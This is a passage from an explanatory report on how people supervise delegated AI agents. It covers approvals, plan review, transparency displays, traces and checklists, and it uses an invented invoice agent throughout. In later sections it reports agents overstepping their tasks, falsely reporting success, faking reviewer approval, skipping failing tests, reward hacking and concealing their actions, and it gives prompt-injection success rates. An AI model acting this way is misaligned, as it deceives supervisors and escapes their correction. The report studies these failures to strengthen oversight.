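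Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also strengthened the check since then, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The 89 percent in the tester study came from clearly dangerous commands, but business instructions are often closer to the ambiguous requests. An automated check on the invented invoice agent would have to decide whether permission to settle "small differences" covers a £150 delivery charge, with no more information than the agent has about what the supervisor meant.

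Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It acknowledged in its earlier article that someone who already reviews every action carefully may be worse off with the automated check. This is consistent with the tester study, which measured how people respond to a stream of prompts, not how they review a single change to a payment system when they set aside ten minutes for it.

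### Approving a plan

Reviewing a plan instead of each action gives the person fewer decisions to make and more information for each one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the intended workflow before any consequential work begins. The supervisor can then judge the plan against the goal, which is the part of the work that people using coding agents mostly keep for themselves.

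The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it is a poor measure of whether they catch dangerous ones. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have thought of something to add. Anthropic planted dangerous steps in prompts but not in plans, so there is no comparable detection rate for plans.

Suppose an invoice agent presents its weekly payments as one plan. Of the 200 invoices, 170 match their orders exactly, 20 differ by less than £100, 7 have unlisted delivery charges, and 3 have new bank account details. The supervisor can approve the 170 together, look through the 20, and spend most of the time on the last 10. If the agent asked for approval of each invoice separately, those 10 would look much like the rest.

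Approving the plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In the auditor example, the agent departed from a sound instruction halfway through. The payment system could enforce the invented plan by accepting only the invoice numbers, amounts and accounts on the approved list. Plans for less predictable work are harder to enforce this way, and a few checkpoints during the work may help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps took less total time than confirming once at the end, and saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early.

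### Approving a class of actions

Standing rules let a person decide once about a whole class of actions. Yan also tested these rules by having one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. This group blocked 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the user's request, while people who approved each action separately blocked 60 percent.

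The rules let few of these actions through, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. The group with rules approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions it saw in prompts, compared with 40 percent in the group without rules. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment can't show why. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

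The classes may also have been too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked a ride to the airport that the user had requested, and "always allow" would have permitted the lounge pass. But breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions. They couldn't have known that in advance, and many people like to keep their options open.

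Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient and asking about new ones. Similarly, the invented company could automatically pay matching invoices from suppliers it has paid before, into accounts it has used before. That rule settles most cases in advance but still requires approval for the ones where fraud is most likely. A rule covering all payments would reduce prompts further, but it would also let those riskier payments through.

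### Keeping individual approval for what cannot be undone

Asking a person to approve a single action makes most sense when a mistake would be permanent. If the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, a clerk can move it later, so reviewing each filing decision would take attention for little benefit. But a payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within hours. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends confirming a single step when the action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

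People already try to divide their attention this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so it isn't enough to show fewer prompts if they don't also make the person find something out.

When a supplier's bank account changes, the invented company could require the supervisor to phone the supplier on a number already on file and type in the last four digits of the new account as the supplier reads them out. The prompt would not display the new account number, so the supervisor couldn't complete the approval by clicking or copying. The payment system would reject the agent's request if the digits didn't match. Three ten-minute calls a week would take half an hour. Answering 200 prompts without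 speaking to any supplier would take nearly two hours at 33 seconds each, the median time for the best version tested by Hossain and colleagues.

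## What supervisors need to see and how they check the work

A phone call can verify a single bank account change, but agents take most of their actions without individual approval. Supervisors have to judge those actions from the agents' reports and the connected systems' records. There is usually plenty to read, and some of it is falsely reassuring. In one experiment, a new display made people more confident in their judgments without helping them catch more errors.

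### What to show before, during and after a task

Chen and colleagues, who studied teams of people and military robots, developed a model in 2014 of what an agent should disclose about its decisions. The model's first level covers the agent's goals, plans and current actions. The second covers its reasons and constraints, and the third covers its projected outcomes, including the chance of failure and other uncertainty. These levels respectively support perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of Endsley's account of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains the model and reviews experiments on it.

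Applied to a delegated task, the model gives a list like this:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and actions | The agent's reading of the goal; its plan | The current step; changes made so far | All changes made; evidence that the task succeeded |
| Reasons | The limits it is applying; why it chose this plan | Why it has departed from the plan | What it assumed where the instructions were silent |
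| Outcomes and uncertainty | The expected result; which steps will be permanent | What it has failed to confirm | Remaining doubts; what people can still undo, and until when |

The agent's interpretation of the goal is probably the easiest item to provide. In the invented invoice case, the agent took "small" differences to mean up to 5 percent. If it had stated this before the first payment, the supervisor could have corrected it in seconds.

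Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, give a similar list based on their experience of building agents. Five of their twelve challenges concern what the agent has to convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has achieved the goal, and what side effects it has caused. When they asked ChatGPT to chart the features of a public dataset about leaves, it drew the chart from simulated data. Users can't tell this by looking at a well-drawn chart, so they also need to know where the numbers came from.

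Bansal and colleagues warn that too much detail can overwhelm the user, so showing the whole list all the time is risky. A supervisor needs almost none of it for an invoice that matches its order exactly.

### Testing the transparency model

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

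People performed best with the fullest display. They were better at accepting the agent's recommendation when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, and they didn't take longer or report a higher workload. When Stowers and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment, people again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but they took longer.

More information doesn't always help, though. In another experiment in the 2018 review, an agent recommended route changes for a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted its recommendations less automatically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the fog report, they did about as badly as people given no reason. The researchers suspect that the age was hard to interpret, since an hour-old report of fog may no longer be true.

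These results support giving reasons that a person can compare with something they already know. A supervisor who reads "paid the delivery charge because it was under 5 percent" can object at once. The researchers wrote the explanations for a fixed set of missions, so they could make sure the reasons were accurate. But a language model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer, as Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) point out in *HANSEL*, a study of how people check web agents.

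### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents for work several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the result.

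Developers set limits by listing things the agent must never delete or by writing standing instructions about the project. One considered these instructions the most important part of the setup and revised them constantly. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did. In one case, another team had set up the agent, and the developer didn't know who had chosen the model.

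Joint planning took more effort. Developers drafted designs with the agent, questioned its choices and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Sometimes they wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show it what they meant. They did this because a design is easier to change than finished code, and because an agent left alone might make a technical decision that conflicts with one it made hours earlier. Developers found it hard to know how much to specify. Some explained things that would be obvious to a colleague but still left out requirements such as security.

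Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had already broken the work into small tasks, which the agent finished so quickly that it was easier to look at the result. The interviews also suggest that watching was of little use. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, while sounding very confident. Another found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, and would instead stop it and start again with a better prompt. Developers mostly noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run.

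Small tasks may explain less now than they did in 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong unobserved, but few people who delegate four hours of work would want to watch the agent do it.

The developers said the most about later review. How carefully they reviewed code depended on how it would be used. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

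Reviewing an agent's code was slow because the developers hadn't written it. One developer spent a long time trying to understand a program just to change the font size. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change something elsewhere, so the developer had to review everything again after a correction. An invoice agent could reduce this repeated reviewing by listing exactly which payments and records had changed since the supervisor last looked.

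The study is a good source on what skilled users do, but not on how common or effective each practice is. Most participants came from one rich company where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Dhanorkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the four forms partly reflect the interview questions.

### Whether joint planning improves the work

In a larger experiment, joint planning did not reliably improve the results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people completing six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, with an agent in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan before it started. Separately, about half could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

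In the currency task, the plan looked sensible but put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out a transaction every time it followed the original plan. Of the people who saw this plan but could not edit it, 80 to 89 percent trusted it. Only 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it got the right result, although a tutorial had explained the format.

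Editing could also make a good plan worse. The agent's original plan for setting some alarms was correct and succeeded about 92 percent of the time. When people could edit it, the success rate fell to about 78 percent. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans and increased people's mental effort.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date. There is less reason to think people have become better at spotting a plausible but faulty plan. However, the participants were paid online workers doing assigned tasks in an unfamiliar format, whereas the developers in the interviews knew their own projects and could add facts the agent lacked.

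Joint planning probably helps most there. In the invented invoice case, the supervisor could ask the purchasing manager about the £150 delivery charge and add the answer to the plan. Rewording steps that already work adds nothing and can do harm, as the alarm task shows.

### Four shortcuts in review

The developers had more output than they could read, so they relied on four shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to limited time, and ask which are worth keeping. The interviews aren't enough to answer that question, but other studies and some arithmetic help.

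Many developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work and assumed that if the plan looked right, the result was too. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent produced a correct result only 67 percent of the time even when the final plan had the highest rating. In a trip-planning task, the agent often followed a correct plan until it had to choose an itinerary, then chose one that didn't fit the request. Without human involvement, it succeeded 6 percent of the time.

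Current agents follow plans much better than earlier ones did, but a plan still describes work that hasn't happened yet. Supervisors can use it to judge whether the approach makes sense. It is good evidence about the result only if another system, such as the payment system, enforces the plan.

The developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. One thought that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. The more likely a test is to fail when the work is wrong, the more a pass proves. Suppose 3 percent of the invented agent's payments are wrong, and an automated test passes every correct payment. If the test catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, only 0.3 percent of the payments that pass are wrong. If it catches 10 percent, the figure is 2.7 percent, so the supervisor learns almost nothing from a pass.

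A test that compares the payment with the invoice total is weak, because a duplicate or forged invoice would pass. Tests that the agent writes itself can also be weak, because if it has misread the instruction, its tests will probably contain the same misreading. Tests are most convincing when someone who knows the requirements wrote them before the work began and has seen them fail on deliberately bad examples.

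Another shortcut was to skim summaries, explanations and parts of the output for anything odd. Skimming works for errors that look odd, such as a missing file or an invoice for £50,000 from a supplier that usually charges £5,000, but it works much less well for errors that resemble ordinary work. If 6 of the hypothetical company's 200 weekly payments are wrong, a supervisor who opens 10 at random has a 27 percent chance of opening at least one of the bad ones, and must then recognize the error. Random checks over several months can still give a useful estimate of the error rate, but they can't establish that all of a particular week's payments are correct.

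Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they were out of their depth. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code looked legitimate. This is the least defensible of the four, because people are relying on the agent where they are least able to notice its mistakes. A better check is to run the work on cases with known answers, or to ask someone who knows the subject.

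One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But two agents that read the same forged email may well both treat it as genuine. Checking for agreement helps catch random errors, but it is almost no protection against errors caused by a bad source or an ambiguous instruction.

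### Traces, summaries and direct evidence

An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results. It is the most complete account of the agent's work, but most of it does not help a supervisor check whether the work is right. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 runs by web agents, averaging about 12 steps each, and found that only a quarter of the steps contained anything a person needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

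Better displays make a trace easier to search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about long runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. People took 90 seconds per question and got 93 percent right with a display that separated different kinds of activity, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing dashboard. One very low score accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. The questions included rough hints about where to look and covered only what had happened. A supervisor also has to work out which questions to ask and judge whether what happened was acceptable.

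Summaries are quicker to read but can repeat the agent's mistakes. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent whose users can edit its plan, take over the browser, approve important actions and check the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used this system, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

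In one study, participants ran three tasks at once and could use all of these controls. Among completed attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders was wrong, as were 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log showed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two items.

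For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary and asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct:

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to supporting screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

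People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed the process most prominently and did worst, perhaps because an agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence of steps is sensible. The checklist drew attention to whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. These figures are only suggestive, because there were few tasks and they differed between summaries.

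Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a fuller interface, with links from each requirement to the relevant part of the trace, and compared it with the original display on a balanced set of tasks. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the original.

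But the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small improvement came entirely from two right answers that they had rejected with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Part of the reason may be that the checklist put a green check mark beside any requirement that the trace described as met, even if it wasn't. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect on accuracy, but it doesn't support expecting a large one.

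A list of requirements therefore helps in deciding what to check, but the agent shouldn't judge whether it met them. It is usually better to check the system of record, meaning the system whose entries the company treats as authoritative. This is the bank's ledger for payments and the warehouse system for deliveries. In the pizza case it was the cart.

Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent pays the packaging supplier twice. The trace contains both requests among dozens of other steps. The plan includes only one payment because the agent didn't plan the second. A summary probably shows that the agent paid the invoice, which is true but leaves out the second payment. The bank's list of payments to that supplier shows two consecutive entries of £5,150.

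Supervisors need direct evidence in a form that can reveal the agent's errors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. A link to the property website may open its home page without the agent's search, filters or sorting, so the user has to reconstruct them. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct the search right there. In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed for the tasks they completed correctly.

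HANSEL selected 86 percent of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary. Because it missed about one in seven, supervisors need a way to get from the selected evidence to the full trace, especially when that evidence seems insufficient.

Software can also do some of the checking before a person looks. Zhao and colleagues tested an automated manager, a language model that divides a task into criteria and checks the agent's files against each one. They asked small models to produce 15 files from a set of patient records. After one audit and a chance to correct the work, completion rose from 44 to 78 percent for one model and from 92 to 98 percent for the largest. The score measured only whether the files existed. Automating that check is useful, but someone else still has to review what the files contain.

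Systems of record have limits too. The hypothetical warehouse system can't show whether the missing cartons are in the yard, and the bank's ledger shows which account received the money but not whether that account belongs to the supplier.

### A report to check in a minute

The invented agent might write this completion report about the packaging invoice: "Invoice processed successfully. Order, delivery and bank details verified. Payment complete." The supervisor cannot check any of this without redoing the work. "Verified" could mean that the agent phoned the supplier or that it found a matching email. Even if every statement is true, the report leaves out how much the agent paid and to which account.

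Now suppose the agent works under the fuller terms, which allow payment only for goods recorded as received, and the supplier accepts part payments. The company holds outgoing payments until 5 p.m. A better report of the same invented case could look like this:

| Item | Report | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Pay for recorded goods; hold charges that are not on the order | The agent's written terms |
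| Action taken | Queued £4,750 for 380 cartons, to the account on file | All payments to this supplier in the past 30 days |
| Held back | £250 for 20 cartons not recorded as received; £150 for delivery | Warehouse receipt and order |
| Problem during the work | The bank did not answer at first; the agent checked the queue before trying again | The same list of payments, which should show £4,750 once |
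| Doubt | The invoice gives a new bank account that nobody has confirmed | Supplier record, which should show no change |
| Still reversible | The supervisor can cancel the payment until 5 p.m. | Payment queue |
| Answer needed | Did anyone agree to pay for delivery? | Purchasing manager |

The supervisor opens the list of payments and sees one entry for £4,750, to the right account. The warehouse receipt shows 380 cartons, and the supplier record shows no change. Checking these three screens takes about a minute, at about 20 seconds each. The delivery question takes longer, but it is a new decision the supervisor would have had to make anyway. The supervisor also has a reason to phone the supplier about the account before 5 p.m., since the payment may bounce if the old account has closed.

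The report should open the full list of recent payments to the supplier, because a page for a single payment would look the same if the supplier had been paid twice. The amounts and account numbers should come directly from the bank and the warehouse system. If the agent enters them, the supervisor can only compare the agent's claims with figures the agent supplied.

Checking all 200 invoices for one minute each would still take 3 hours and 20 minutes a week, half as long as approving them at two minutes each. The company could reserve the full report for the 10 or so unusual invoices. For the others, software could compare the invoices with the bank's ledger and flag any that the company has paid twice or for the wrong amount. That comparison would miss a forged invoice that matches a real order, so the supervisor should still open a few ordinary payments each week. The supervisor should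 choose them at random, because an agent can't be relied on to select the cases it has misinterpreted.

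## How the supervisor's and the agent's understanding come apart

A supervisor can be wrong about the work by Wednesday even if the agent's report on Monday was accurate. The two may have started with different readings of the task, or one of them may have lost or missed information since. Usually nothing alerts them when this happens, and both carry on as though they agreed.

### Five routes to a misunderstanding

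Sometimes the supervisor and the agent understand the goal differently from the start. Suppose the supervisor in the invented invoice case asks the agent to clear the backlog by the end of the month, and means that the company should pay what it owes. The agent tries only to reduce the number of open invoices, so it rejects 40 disputed ones, which closes them just as payment would.

An instruction can also drop out of the agent's working memory, the text that the language model processes at each step. That text has a maximum length, so in a long job the software around the model condenses or removes older material. On Monday, the hypothetical supervisor tells the agent to hold all payments to a supplier whose cartons arrived damaged. By Thursday, the agent has worked through 150 invoices and its condensed notes no longer mention the hold, so it pays the supplier.

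The supervisor's and the agent's understanding can also differ because one of them doesn't learn of a change. Suppose an agent reads an order at 10:00 and the supervisor cancels it at 10:15. If the agent doesn't learn of the cancellation, it may still pay for the order at 10:30.

Outdated records can mislead both the supervisor and the agent. For example, if an order system still lists last year's carton price, the agent will reject a correct invoice, and a supervisor who checks the same record will agree.

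The last way their understanding can diverge is through a false report of success. In the hypothetical example, the agent submits a payment and reports the invoice as paid, but the bank rejects the payment overnight. By then, the supervisor has already assured the supplier that the money is on its way.

These problems need different precautions. If the agent restates the goal before it starts, the supervisor can correct a misreading, but this doesn't help if the agent loses an instruction three days later. A hold in the payment system would still work then because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Because the supervisor and the agent both believe the outdated price, comparing their views won't reveal the error. Someone with separate knowledge, such as the purchasing manager, has to show that both are wrong.

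### Collaborative Gym

The most detailed count of such breakdowns comes from tests of models that are now several generations old. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), first posted in December of that year, tested agents built on GPT-4o and other models in a web workspace where a person and an agent could edit the same document and message each other at any time. Ninety-nine people used it for 150 sessions, 50 on each of three tasks: planning a trip, analyzing a table of data, and writing the literature review for a research paper.

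The agent in these sessions ran on GPT-4o and chose before each step between working on the task, sending a message and waiting. Three of the researchers then went through the sessions and marked the failures. They found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions and failures of situation awareness in 40 percent. The commonest types in each group, and some of the others, were:

| Failure | Share of sessions |
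|---|---|
| **Communication (any type)** | **65%** |
| Gave no progress updates or notice that it had finished | 33% |
| Acted without announcing or confirming the action first | 29% |
| Did not ask when the request was unclear | 11% |
| **Situation awareness (any type)** | **40%** |
| Took a critical action without confirmation | 18% |
| Repeated questions, neglecting earlier exchanges | 13% |
| Treated a request as unrelated to the rest of the session | 11% |
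| Stopped following instructions as the session went on | 10% |

In one session with communication failures, the agent did not report its progress and then summarized its own actions incorrectly, which left the person confused about the state of the work. In a session with failures of situation awareness, the agent got stuck in a loop on code that kept failing in the same way, without asking for help or using the person's suggestions.

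The failures were probably less serious than the 65 percent figure suggests. It includes sessions in which the agent merely gave no estimate of how long a task would take, and it doesn't measure how much harm each failure did. Shao and colleagues point out that a workspace could prevent some of the failures by displaying each of the agent's actions as it happens. The 10 percent of sessions in which the agent stopped following instructions are more worrying, since an invoice agent with that fault could ignore a payment hold.

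The same agent could also communicate well. When one person asked it to study how COVID-19 had affected birth rates, it found words in a column that should have contained only numbers. It asked whether to remove those rows or replace the values, and waited for an answer. If it had dropped the rows without asking, the person would have received an analysis of data they hadn't agreed to use.

Despite the failures, people mostly preferred what they had made with the agent to what a similar agent produced alone from their original request. The joint result won 86 percent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for reviews of earlier work. The last figure is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 53 to 79 percent. People may have favored the joint result because they had helped to make it. But the main reason is probably that a traveler's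 first request rarely includes all their preferences, and the agent working alone had no way to learn the rest.

People finished all 150 tasks with their agents, largely because they themselves made sure the work got done. When a language model played the human part instead, the pairs often failed to finish. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a travel plan 99 percent of the time on its own but only 68 percent with the simulated partner. Having the agent explicitly choose whether to act, send a message or wait raised this to 94 percent, but didn't help the version built on GPT-4o. A company that looks only at finished work may therefore miss how much effort its staff put into guiding an agent.

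Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but there is little research on the question. Mittal and colleagues, who collected the Reddit complaints about agents, also searched for landmarks in the research on each kind of failure, such as heavily cited papers, benchmarks and workshops. By September 2026 they had found 214, of which only 20 dealt with an agent that acts for a user and has to meet that user's expectations.

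### Hearing about changes

In Collaborative Gym, between 21 and 32 percent of people's actions were direct work on the task, such as editing a travel plan, and most of the rest were messages. Each direct edit could leave the agent working from an old version, because a language model, unlike a person looking at the shared document on a screen, receives a change only if the software around it passes it on.

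The workspace therefore notified both sides when the shared document changed, and notified the recipient when a new message arrived. When one side's private material changed, such as the agent's search results, it notified only that side. It also notified both sides when nothing had happened for a set time, which is useful when each is waiting for the other.

To test this design, Shao and colleagues compared it with a version that had no notices and made the person and the agent take turns. They hired 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts, who each used both versions with the same agent. Average satisfaction rose from 3.55 out of 5 with turn-taking to 3.95 for travel and 4.25 for data analysis with notices and free timing. On each task, 14 of the 20 people preferred the version with notices. The finished work barely improved, with scores rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for travel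 plans and from 0.79 to 0.81 for analyses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Everyone used the turn-taking version first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The other version also made two changes at once, letting people step in whenever they wanted and giving the agent notices. People may have liked being able to step in, regardless of the notices, and one participant praised that freedom.

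A notice can come too late or have no effect on what the agent does next. In the invented case of the cancelled order, it would be safer for the agent to reread the order just before paying. Better still, the payment system could refuse any payment linked to a cancelled order. Notices are more useful for changes that affect a whole plan, such as a decision to stop using a supplier, because checking any one record would not catch all the consequences.

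### What users complain about

Collaborative Gym shows how a few prepared tasks went wrong. The Reddit collection covers a wider range of work and newer agents, though most of it is about programming. Mittal and colleagues arranged their 23 kinds of failure in seven groups:

| Group | Share of incidents | An example from a post |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | Processed 50 items one at a time when a simple lookup would have done |
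| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departed from a plan the user had approved |
| Misreporting actions, systems or sources | 17.3% | Reported updating a file that it had not updated |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | Rewrote content when the user wanted only advice |
| Poor manners or judgement in conversation | 6.8% | Agreed with all feedback |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Gave out other customers' names and reservation times |
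| Passing a check without doing the work | 1.9% | Marked failing tests to be skipped |

In 11.5 percent of all incidents, the agent departed from an agreed plan, which matters to supervisors who rely on reviewing plans. In another 10.3 percent, the agent reported actions it had never taken. One user found that 1 of 15 files had not really been updated. The agent had defined a function, but nothing in the program ever called it.

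Misreporting can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. One agent told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. In the invented company, a supervisor given that answer might spend weeks writing emails to suppliers that the agent could have sent.

### Why shares of posts are not failure rates

These percentages don't show how often agents fail. Calculating that would require the total number of tasks, and Reddit has no record of the ones that went well. The 2.7 percent of posts that described a failure isn't a failure rate either, because many posts ask questions or share news, and a single post can cover months of work.

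The shares don't reliably show which failures are most common either. Suppose the invented agent handles 1,000 invoices, runs too long on 20 of them, and falsely reports another 20 as paid. The supervisor notices 18 of the long runs, because the agent is visibly busy, but only 4 of the false reports. If the supervisor complains on Reddit about half of the failures they notice, they post nine complaints about long runs and two about false reports. Long runs then make up 82 percent of the complaints and false reports 18 percent, though the two failures happened equally often.

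Now suppose an update cuts the long runs by two thirds. The hypothetical supervisor now posts three complaints about long runs and, as before, two about false reports. The share of complaints about false reports rises from 18 to 40 percent, although there are no more false reports than before. The same caution applies to any trend in the real collection.

The posts also come from particular communities. People who run small models on their own computers complained more about agents that never finish, while Claude users complained more about misreporting and flattery. The language model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample, so the results may overrepresent the failures that were described most clearly.

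*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives something closer to a rate. It examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent, or roughly 170. In some of these cases, agents falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. The 2 percent figure can't be compared directly with the 10.3 percent from Reddit, which is a share of complaints. It also covers only severe cases in programming, and an invoice agent might do better or worse.

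### Serious failures that people expect to miss

Mittal and colleagues also had each of their 73 survey participants rate five of 23 kinds of failure by how severe they would be and how easy to notice. Participants tended to judge the more severe failures harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exact opposites.

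People rated bypassing a security control and exposing information as the most severe failures, at 4.24 and 4.14 out of 5. They rated an agent misstating which tools it had at only 1.83. They also considered it serious and hard to catch when an agent took a consequential action without asking or reported actions that never happened. The invented agent could do both by changing a supplier's bank account and then reporting only that it had paid the invoice.

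These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. Unfamiliar failures may therefore seem more serious and harder to notice than they are. But people can't report a failure they never noticed. Only 1 of 14 participants reported experiencing an exposure of information, and there is no way to tell how many of the other 13 had missed one.

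The survey also shows that it isn't enough to ask people what has gone wrong. Before the participants saw any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. A manager who asks the hypothetical supervisor "Any problems with the agent this month?" will probably hear about one or two memorable incidents. Going through a list of possible failures would help the supervisor remember more.

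People most often proposed better instructions when asked what they would change after a failure, and these made up 36 percent of their longer-term remedies. When an agent had misreported its work, they turned to checking the work themselves. One participant threw away an agent's work and redid it after finding that the agent had changed more than the task required. That participant now always reviews the code changes and doesn't trust the agent's summary of them.

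### When the agent reports success

An agent may falsely report success because it missed an error, as when a bank rejects a payment after the agent has moved on. Or it may have found a way to satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training can cause this, because a model rewarded for passing checks may learn to pass them by any means available.

Suppose the invented company judges its agent by how many invoices fail to match their orders. The agent could bring the number to zero by editing the orders. Its report that every invoice now matches would be true, and a supervisor who compared invoices with orders would find nothing wrong. To catch the edits, the supervisor would have to check the orders' history for changes made after the invoices arrived.

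Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest share, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

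TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If the hypothetical invoice agent had 50 such chances each week, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean one false result about every two and a half weeks. A rate of 4.1 percent would mean about two a week, and 62.8 percent about 31.

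Those figures hold for an accounts department only if it presents the same temptations as Gray Swan's scenarios, and it may well not. Their range is still a good reason to verify reported success, and to do so again when the company switches models.

Gray Swan also tested how easily instructions planted in a prompt could change a model's behavior, which is another way an agent can end up with a goal its supervisor never gave it. The attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent against a model from Nvidia. An agent that reads emails from strangers, like the invented one, needs a good result on both this test and the one for cheating.

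METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives examples of the worst cases. It lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and also took some step to avoid detection or conceal its actions. As with Reddit, a list of known incidents doesn't show how often they happen, and it would leave out any that an agent successfully concealed.

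### The Replit database

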